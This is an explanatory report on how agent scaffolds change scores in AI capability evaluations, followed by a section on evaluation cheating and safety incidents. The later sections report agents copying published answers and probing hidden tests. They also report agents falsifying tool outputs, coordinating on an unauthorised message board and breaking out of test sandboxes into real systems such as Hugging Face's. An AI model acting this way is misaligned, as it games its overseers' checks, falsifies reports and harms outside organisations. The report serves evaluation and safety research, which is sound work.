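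| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Robot code | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| Avoiding screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |

This comparison between agents and people doesn't show what the tools contributed, because every agent had them. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they had to write Python without AI help, although a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program for the first task. The experts' scores varied so much that the mean is a poor summary. On fragment design, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, at the 58th percentile of the experts, and Qwen3.5 scored 0.76, at the 92nd.

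The team excluded refusals from the scores, which leaves further gaps in the results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 on fragment design but refused more than half the samples. Three models refused the screening task every time, so their ability to do it is unknown.

The team also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model instructions and photographs of the equipment, ran its code and returned any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a better success rate than in simulation. The researchers attribute the improvement to the assistant, who kept running the code until the errors were gone, whereas in simulation the model did not always use the simulator it had to check its work. If so, a scaffold that forces the model to check its work may matter as much as having the tool. But the robot and the instructions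 were also different, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

The score on such a task also depends on which programs and databases the tester supplies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses two of the tasks, limits its conclusions to the screening tools and reference data the agent had.

It can help to test how well an agent chooses tools separately from how well it operates them, as RAND did with seven agents and a range of biological programs. Better tool descriptions may be enough to help an agent that chooses badly, but not one that chooses well and then gets stuck. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that agents can already choose and operate tools at an initial level, which may reduce the expertise users need. It also warns that agents may learn to imitate restricted tools using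 published papers and open-source software. A test that removes a restricted tool but leaves web search and code execution may therefore partly measure how well the agent can replace that tool.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). Cell-free synthesis produces proteins using the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, software checked that the robots could prepare them, and GPT-5 received the measured yields for the next round. After six rounds in six months, the best mixture produced a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the published record of $698, and its yield was 27% higher.

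The team re-tested the best mixtures, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the experiment had no control group, and the contribution of GPT-5's tools is unclear. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access, a computer and data-analysis packages. In the same round, it received more detailed data and the paper describing the previous record, and the team had improved the DNA template and the cell extract. Smith and colleagues credit the improvement to these changes jointly.

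The published figures also suggest that GPT-5 was not responsible for some of the saving. Multiplying cost per gram by yield gives about $1,680 per litre of reaction for the earlier record and $1,280 for the new mixture. About $335 of that $400 difference comes from using less cell extract and DNA, and only about $65 comes from the other reagents. The robots normally added the same amounts of extract and DNA to every well, so GPT-5 does not seem to have chosen those amounts. Its mixtures may have helped keep the yield high with less of both, but so may the better extract.

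Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared and loaded the materials, and adjusted solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately. They also bought many of the extra reagents that GPT-5 suggested. Only two of 480 plates had serious design flaws, but this low error rate was partly due to a software check that screened GPT-5's designs. Some designs failed the check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed.

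A better test of GPT-5's contribution would compare it with a conventional optimisation program and a random search, each given the same robots, materials and number of experiments. *Crucible* uses random search as the zero point for its optimisation tasks, so an agent gets no credit for results expected by chance.

### Using a demonstration without a matched baseline

With or without a baseline, a successful demonstration is good evidence that a model can do a task with the tools and human help it received. A developer deciding on safeguards should not wait for an ablation before acting on that evidence. But the tester should list everything that people supplied, including fixed settings and corrections, and should not credit the result to the model or the tools alone. A demonstration gives no success rate unless the developer also reports the failed attempts.

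As with Incalmo, running the tools from a simple script would help show what the model itself contributes. The reactant task in ChemToolAgent comes close to this comparison. The conventional program and the agents both scored 42%, while the models alone scored 0%. The agent adds little for a trained chemist who can already run the program, but it may make everything the program can do available to a novice who can't. A tester who uses such scores to judge uplift therefore has to specify who would otherwise operate the tools.

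## Scaffolds in autonomy tests, and whether stronger models still need them

Autonomy tests measure how much of a long job an agent can finish without human help. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives two reasons for running them. A model might automate AI research and speed up the arrival of more dangerous systems, or it might copy itself onto other computers and keep running outside anyone's control, which METR calls rogue replication. Unlike the laboratory demonstrations, where staff loaded materials and corrected faults, an autonomy test has no staff to help, so the scaffold has to supply whatever the model lacks.

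Autonomy tests mostly consist of long software tasks, research on AI itself, and steps towards self-replication. On software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% of the time by mid-2025. Its RepliBench tests cover skills needed for self-replication, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto a machine and staying there. The tests are simplified, and the institute cautions that success on them does not guarantee success in a real setting.

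### How the scaffold enters a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The estimate takes three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take.
2. The agent attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a falling curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

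The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A better scaffold raises the success rates in the second step, which raises h by an amount that depends on b. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes, and a new scaffold multiplies its odds of success on every task by 1.5. Its success rate on one-hour tasks then rises from 50% to 60%, and its horizon rises to 90 minutes if b is 1 or 135 minutes if b is 0.5.

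The estimates are also very uncertain. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

METR ran five models on the same tasks in two systems when it moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Under Inspect, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, and both models had significantly lower success rates. METR took this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. However, on METR's newer set of tasks, each model's horizon was almost the same in both systems.

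A trend across models also depends on how much work went into each model's scaffold. According to Starace, whose study of scaffolds on GAIA appears below, the original time-horizon researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did lighter work on the rest. They treated the published horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

### Early results on machine-learning work

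Scaffolds made a large difference to autonomy scores in 2024. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench's data-science competitions with three different scaffolds, for up to 24 hours per competition. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB.

AIDE's designers built it for such competitions, while the other two are general-purpose. The agent submitted a valid entry in roughly half its attempts with each scaffold, so the scores differed mostly because some entries were better than others. With OpenHands and MLAB, the agent tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although its instructions were to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve until the time ran out or it had produced 500 candidate solutions. With MLAB, the agent also often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled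 its context.

Only GPT-4o was tested with all three scaffolds, so the experiment cannot show whether the order of models would change between scaffolds. With AIDE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won medals in 7.6% of competitions, about the same as GPT-4o. But comparing Claude's score with AIDE to GPT-4o's score with MLAB would make Claude look nearly ten times as good.

The order of models did change in a later OpenAI benchmark. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and up to 12 hours to reproduce each one's results from scratch. (Giulio Starace is not the Jason Starace of the GAIA study.) A language model graded the work against detailed lists of requirements agreed with the papers' authors. The first scaffold, BasicAgent, was a simple loop with a command line, Python, a browser and a file reader. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped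 early, claiming to have finished or to have met a problem it could not solve. The team therefore built IterativeAgent, which removed the option of stopping and told the model to work in small steps.

| Model | Score with BasicAgent | Score with IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Claude scored about 8 points higher than o1 with BasicAgent and about 8 points lower with IterativeAgent. Switching to IterativeAgent raised the scores of the models that had been stopping early and lowered the score of Claude, which had not. The team suspected that it had tuned the new prompts in a way that suited OpenAI's reasoning models, and that Claude might regain the lead if BasicAgent were changed only to prevent early stopping. The experiment cannot show whether this is right, because IterativeAgent changed both the stopping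 rule and the prompts.

These models are now old, but *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same base model still gets dramatically different results in different scaffolds on machine-learning work. The paper promotes a training method meant to work in any scaffold, which was some reason to stress the problem.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own scaffolds

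METR's scaffolds have also drawn the opposite complaint, that they are too simple to show what current models can do. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in practical ability came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's harness is "almost certainly worse". It also claims that METR does not test models in either product. A commenter who appears to work at METR replied that METR had tested both.

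METR published the most careful of those tests in February 2026. Its usual scaffolds are the simple ReAct loop and Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. Codex is also a simple loop, with a better file-editing tool. Claude Code adds helper agents that the main agent can start as needed. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and their developers optimised them for their own models.

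The researcher compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. He resampled the results many times and recalculated both scaffolds' horizons each time. Claude Code gave the longer horizon in 50.7% of the resamples, close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds were equal. Codex gave the longer horizon in 14.5%, so Triframe was usually ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

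These percentages show which scaffold was more often ahead, not by how much. Claude Code's true horizon could be 20% or 30% longer than ReAct's, and the test could miss the difference because it has too few long tasks. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold does not make a huge difference for these two models. It had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

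A shortage of tokens probably does not explain Claude Code's result, since Opus 4.5's horizon barely changed with four times the budget. METR did not report the same check for GPT-5 in Codex, which had 16 million tokens per attempt.

Another limit is that the test used plain GPT-5, and Codex might work better with GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI trained for it. The researcher doubted that switching would more than double the horizon. He also called his adaptation of the two products rough, and thought that extra prompting against giving up early might help moderately. The scoring program at first rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so he rescored those runs.

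The transcripts suggest why products that work well for programmers might gain little here. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wished, but no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, realised only then that the result was poor, and submitted it anyway. A person supervising the agent would have corrected both mistakes, so the test is weak evidence of how much these products help an attacker who does that.

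### A gap that narrowed on SWE-bench

The UK AI Security Institute's evidence covers a longer period. On SWE-bench, it compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with the strongest agent that used an outside developer's scaffold. The outside scaffolds' advantage was largest in late 2024, when they provided "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". Historically, a new model in the simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent. In the institute's latest tests, the gap between the two approaches had begun to narrow.

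The institute's "almost 40%" could mean percentage points or a relative increase, and the difference is large. From a baseline of 40%, a relative increase of that size would give about 56%, while an increase in points would give almost 80%. Starace cites work from the same era by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a version of SWE-bench with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. That is a gain of 29 points, or a relative increase of 88%, which doesn't resolve the ambiguity. It is safest to use the institute's figure as evidence of a large early gap and not to calculate anything from it.

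The narrowing is also weaker evidence than it appears, because any gap in points has to shrink as scores approach 100%. The gain from 33% to 62.2% multiplies the odds of success by about 3.3. The same improvement in the odds would take a model from 80% to only 93%, a gain of 13 points instead of 29, even though the scaffold helped just as much by that measure. The institute names this saturation as a possible explanation, along with the time developers need to adapt their scaffolds to a new model. Outside developers also compete on the public SWE-bench ranking, so part of their scaffolds' early advantage may have come from fitting that benchmark.

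### Five models and three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace's study from June 2026 is the main evidence that stronger models still gain. It was preregistered, meaning that he published his predictions and plan of analysis before he collected the data. One prediction was that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. He ran five models on 53 easier GAIA questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). The scaffolds were:

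- ReAct, in the version that comes with Inspect.
- A planner-actor-rater scaffold, in which one role plans, another acts with the tools, and a third reviews the answer and can send it back.
- A planner-executor scaffold, in which the model first writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh start.

The middle columns of the table show the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs spoiled by a software defect. The last column compares only the planner-actor-rater and planner-executor scaffolds on Level 2.

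| Model | Level 1 gap | Level 2 gap | Level 2, the two planning scaffolds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The gap shrank as Anthropic's models got stronger, which Starace had predicted, but only on the easier questions. Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. A statistical test confirmed that scaffolds affected some models more than others. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

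That conclusion is reasonable, but the study gives weaker support to the claim that the gap grows. The Level 2 intervals for the three Anthropic models overlap heavily, so their order could be due to chance. The difference between a best and a worst score also can't be negative, so chance alone produces a gap even among identical scaffolds. GPT-5.5, for example, has a gap even though none of the direct comparisons between two of its scaffolds shows a clear difference.

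The unequal tools are a more serious problem. ReAct had a browser that the agent operated page by page and no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds shared a search tool and an editor. Opus's 28 points come from comparing ReAct with one of the others. The last column of the table compares two scaffolds that had the same tools. There the gap falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, and the last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Anthropic's models, then, the cleanest comparison in the study fits the prediction that Starace rejected. It fits less well for Gemini, which still gained 11 points from the planner-executor scaffold. The comparison also can't show what a plain ReAct loop would have scored with the better search tool.

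The software defect adds further doubt because it spoiled 314 runs, all of them with Anthropic's models in the planning scaffolds. When an agent tried to fetch a web page, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that its own published software could not read. If those runs count as failures, Opus's gap on the harder questions is only 14 points. Questions that require more browsing were more likely to trigger the defect and may also be harder, so the true gap probably lies between 14 and 28 points.

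Starace had also planned to use the models' reasoning mode, in which they think at length before acting, but left it off because the cost was unpredictable. This keeps the comparison between scaffolds fair, but it probably increases the benefit of those with a separate planning step, which supplies some of the thinking that reasoning mode would have provided. The study therefore shows that a poor set-up can greatly lower a strong model's score, but not how much lower Opus would score in a simple loop with reasoning and good search.

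### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The largest recent difference between scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score reflects how few actions it needs compared with people, not just the share of games solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports scores of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

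In the Standard scaffold, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction when the conversation grows long. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, so the fairer comparison is along each row here:

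| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter raises the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort. At maximum effort, the run with the adapter also cost less, about $17,300 instead of $26,100. A tester who lowered the reasoning effort to save money would have reached very different estimates of the same model's ability in the two scaffolds.

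ARC Prize changed two features at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed. In the bottom row, the Provider Adapter added more than 60 points even with reasoning switched off, when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or a fuller record of past moves, probably accounts for much of that gain.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized ARC Prize's official scaffold for discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score,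 but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later supported the same conclusion.

It is hard to say whether the stronger model gained more. Astra gained more points than Sol (36 versus 25), but Sol's score nearly tripled, while Astra's rose by a factor of 1.6. The two models were also tested on different sets of games.

The two scaffolds have already caused confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the official test. Sol's figure came from the Standard scaffold, with which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

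ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard scaffold tests every model under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter result usually matters more for a dangerous-capability test, since an attacker has no reason to give up a feature that the developer offers to everyone.

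### What each baseline already contained

The evidence for fading gains and the evidence for lasting ones conflict less once the baselines are set side by side.

| Comparison | What the baseline had | What the other scaffold changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Opus 4.5 | A loop that worked well for long software tasks | Longer prompts, to-do lists, helper agents | None detected |
| UK AI Security Institute, SWE-bench | A simple loop | The best outside scaffold at the time | Almost 40% in late 2024, later smaller |
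| Starace, Opus 4.7 on harder questions | A loop with a page-by-page browser, reasoning off | Planning and review, a search tool, an editor | 14 to 28 points |
| ARC Prize, Astra at maximum effort | The model's own notes | Retained reasoning and compaction | 36 points |

In METR's comparison, the baseline agent could already run commands, see the results and work for millions of tokens. Claude Code mainly added advice on how to organise the work, which a model can learn in training. In the ARC-AGI-3 comparison, the baseline scaffold deleted the model's earlier reasoning. However capable a model is, it cannot use deleted reasoning or read a file without a tool that opens files.

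This suggests that strong models need less guidance from a scaffold but still need the tools it provides. Some results from cyber tests fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could attack a simulated network without the Incalmo toolkit, but it still had a command line. Newer models also gain more from large token budgets, which they can use only if the scaffold manages their context. In a separate trial by ARC Prize, Astra had a sandbox for running code, and wrote its own map readers, search programs and planners for each game. A strong model may be able to build much of its own scaffold if the tester gives it a place to write and run code.

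This distinction has exceptions. Rearranging Gemini's planning steps raised its GAIA score by 11 points with the same tools, and METR's researcher still thought that a prompt telling the model not to give up early might help. Some equipment also becomes more important as models change. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning in the conversation, so a generic scaffold that worked well with older models may handicap a new one. The gap between scores with a generic scaffold and scores with a suitable one can therefore be wider for a stronger model, even if that model needs less advice.

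There is no good evidence that testers can stop working on scaffolds when models improve. The case that scaffolds help stronger models less is strongest for software tasks, where elaborate scaffolding is added to an agent loop that already has good tools. That case depends largely on results from two models in METR's study, which could have missed a moderate gain.

### Testing again when the model changes

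A scaffold's gain, or lack of gain, on one model should not be assumed to hold for the next. The scaffold that works best for a family of models can also change. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which uses several copies of the model. On GAIA's harder questions, however, Anthropic's models did better with several roles, while GPT-5.5 showed no clear benefit. The tasks, tools and model versions all differed, so neither result is a safe guide to the next Claude or GPT.

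For each new model, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Begin with a simple loop that has all the basic equipment: the tools an attacker would have, reasoning switched on, earlier reasoning retained where the developer allows it, compaction, and a budget that the agent can see.
2. Run the model on the development tasks in this loop and in at least one other scaffold. The best candidates are the developer's own product and whichever scaffold worked best for the previous model.
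3. Keep the tools and the token limit the same in each. If one scaffold comes with a better search tool, give that tool to the others too.
4. Read some of the failed attempts. An agent that stops after ten minutes, waits for a user or repeats work it has already done probably needs a change to the scaffold.
5. Use the scaffold that did best for the final score. If the differences are within the noise, the simple loop is the better choice, because it is cheaper and easier for others to reproduce.

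To measure progress since the last model, the tester also has to run the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one. Suppose the old model scored 30% in the old scaffold and the new model scores 55% in the new one. If the old model would score 50% in the new scaffold, most of the apparent progress came from the scaffold. If it would still score 30%, the new scaffold did not help the old model, and the tester needs the new model's score in the old scaffold to tell whether the improvement depends on the new scaffold. When the old model is no longer available, the tester can still run the new one in both scaffolds and publish both scores with labels, as ARC Prize does.

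## Finding false gains and running tests safely

A higher score with a better scaffold is evidence of a dangerous skill only if the agent used that skill to succeed. An agent with a browser may find the answer on a website, and one with a command line may find it on the test machine or tamper with the scoring program. A model without these tools can at most remember an answer from training. Shortcuts therefore mostly inflate the scaffolded agent's score, and a tester can mistake the increase for a gain in skill. Technical faults can instead hide a real gain.

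### Answers the agent did not work out

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test records for cheating and found that models had used the internet to get walkthroughs and answers for capture-the-flag tasks. Keeping test material out of a model's training data doesn't prevent this, because a model can find solutions posted after its training ended.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of the problem. In the mildest, the search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's number, which draws the agent towards material about the test. In the next, the agent finds context that narrows down the possible answers to the question. In the worst, it finds the answer and only has to copy it. Blocking only the pages that contain answers does not prevent the two milder forms.

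*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from CTFusion, a benchmark that uses live security competitions. Web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, but several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions. Without a count of those flags, nobody can tell how much of the 11-point gain came from copying rather than better research.

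Agents can also exploit the scorer. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and saw the model use intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package but got hold of the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

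Testers sometimes give agents the solution by accident. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a Cybench task in a configuration file on the test system. It says solutions can also leak through leftover solution files and through the version histories of programming projects, which can contain the later fix that the agent is supposed to write.

AISI studied such behaviour in its own capture-the-flag tests in July 2026. According to CyberScoop, AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. Some false successes involve no cheating. If a task's designer left the flag in plain view on the target machine, an agent that reads it breaks no rule, and a real intruder would also take an exposed password. But that success isn't evidence that the agent can carry out the attack.

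### How agents obtained 1,056 flags

In an August 2026 study, Milner and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 capture-the-flag challenges from four public sets. All six used the same scaffold, in which a planner gives work to helper agents, and each attempt could cost up to $3. The agents made 1,435 attempts and recovered 1,056 flags.

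Two language models then labelled each step of the transcripts. The researchers traced where each flag first appeared and checked whether the agent had already attacked the target. People reviewed every flag that first appeared in an agent's reasoning.

| How the agent obtained the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack on the target | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, which a person verified | 10.9% |
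| Neither | 16.2% |

About 27% of the flags therefore came without an observed attack. That overstates the share of false successes, and the 16.2% is a better estimate, because working out an answer may be a legitimate way to solve some puzzles, such as those in cryptography. The researchers also had no official solutions to compare with, so even the 72.9% of flags that came from a genuine attack may not have come from the one the designer intended.

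Most of the unsupported flags came from poor task design. In 151 cases the agent came across an exposed flag, while in only 17 it recalled the flag or looked it up. Unpublished tasks and a closed network would therefore have prevented few of these false successes. Exposure depended on what the agent did, since only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models.

Milner and colleagues found that requiring an executed attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. These are probably percentage points, because about 27% of flags came without an attack and a relative fall would have averaged about the same. The order of the models also changed considerably, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings.

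The problem was worst on Cybench, where 31.0% of the recovered flags were unsupported, compared with 8.6% on the set with the lowest share of the four. Developers and researchers have often reported Cybench scores that count any correct flag. The unsupported share may differ for other models and scaffolds, but a gap of a few points between two such scores is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

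### Three time horizons for one model

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the treatment of cheating can matter. The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
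| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This can understate a model's skill, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not existed. Counting cheating as success credits the model for a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the estimate's interval is far too wide to be useful.

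METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. For that judgement, METR relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

METR also believes a scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. Two scaffolds may then produce different scores because one encourages cheating or because one discourages it. A comparison of scaffolds should therefore report how often the model cheated with each.

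### Faults that lower the score

Earlier examples of false failures include agents that stopped after a few minutes and a scoring program that rejected correct answers with stray spaces. False failures are common enough to look for routinely. AISI's researchers analysed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and highlighted two quality problems, refusals and faults in tool use.

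A task may also be impossible. ExploitGym, a very difficult cyber benchmark, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the tasks may have no known solution. If all 198 were impossible, a perfect agent would score 78%.

The same fault can cause a false failure or a false success. In two of Milner and colleagues' case studies, a failed network connection kept the agent from reaching the system or file it needed. One agent then produced the flag from memory and remarked that the challenge was well known. The other found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. Both runs counted as successes, but a less resourceful agent would have failed for a reason unrelated to its skill.

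### Five checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, because they often show whether the later ones are necessary:

1. Read the transcripts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also begins with this step. Large tests produce too many transcripts for people to read in full, so CAISI built an AI tool to search them.
2. Trace where the answer came from. Find the first place the flag or answer appears, and check what the agent had done by then.
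3. Rerun the test without network access. If a success disappears, find out whether the agent had needed the network for a legitimate purpose or to look up the solution.
4. Use unpublished tasks. No website has their solutions, and the model cannot have memorised them.
5. Inspect the failures for technical faults. Look for refusals, lost connections, cut-off commands and rejected correct answers, and have a person confirm that the task has a permitted solution.

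An AI that reads transcripts needs human supervision. In Milner and colleagues' study, security researchers judged 92 runs without seeing the AI reader's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its findings of a genuine attack and 86.7% of its findings that there was none. Asking the model under test whether it cheated is a poor substitute for human review, since CyberScoop reports that the models in AISI's study failed to recognise their own cheating. Testers also need a log that the agent cannot reach, because agents can falsify transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that over 7% of the transcripts investigators examined after one incident contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified.

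There is no good shortcut for tracing how an answer was found. Milner and colleagues tried a simple filter for suspicious words in the command that first produced the flag. It matched 28.2% of the recoveries with a genuine attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or a lucky search for an exposed flag, so reviewers need the earlier steps to tell the two apart.

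Neither a closed network nor unpublished tasks can separate copying from useful research on their own. Removing the network also removes documentation and software that an attacker would have. Unpublished tasks may simply be harder or easier than the old ones. In CTFusion, agents scored 14.4% on an older set of tasks and 6.3% in live competitions, and some of that gap may come from difficulty. It is better to test both kinds of task with and without search, as in this invented example:

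| Tasks | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 12% | 24% | 12 |
| Unpublished, of similar difficulty | 12% | 15% | 3 |

Search adds 3 points when there is no solution to find. The other 9 points of the gain on the published tasks probably come from material about those tasks. With small samples, the difference between two gains is very uncertain, so the tester should still trace the individual answers.

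After repairing a fault, the tester should rerun every attempt at the affected task, including the successes. Rerunning only the failures gives the agent extra chances, which raises the expected score even if the repair did nothing. If an agent has a 30% chance of success per attempt and the tester repeats each failure once, the expected score rises from 30% to 51%.

### The cost of realism in July 2026

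Testers connect agents to the internet and switch off safeguards because an attacker might have both advantages. In July 2026, three organisations found that agents being tested had used this freedom against real systems.

OpenAI (2026) ran agents on the ExploitGym test with their network access limited to installing software packages through an internal service. The agents, driven by an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later identified the agents' attempts to look up solutions to the test as a main cause of the incident.

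The intrusion did not improve the score. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but after reading about the benchmark online, they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this. Agents on separate tasks had also shared discoveries through an unauthorised message board, so their attempts were not independent and could not be used to calculate a meaningful pass@k.

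OpenAI had run the agents without the prompts, scaffold and monitoring it uses for its public products. It then built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The production ChatGPT scaffold and system prompt could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. The result comes from OpenAI's own test, but a change that large means a scaffold can affect an agent's conduct as well as its skill. A tester who removes restrictions to find a model's highest score may make the test much more dangerous.

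Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six runs, the earliest in April. The runs took place in an environment from Irregular, the outside testing firm. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left that access open. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

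The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it wasn't. An internal research model eventually stopped. Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It regards them as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment. That conclusion is convenient for a developer, but the false prompt supports it for much of what happened. The prompt doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

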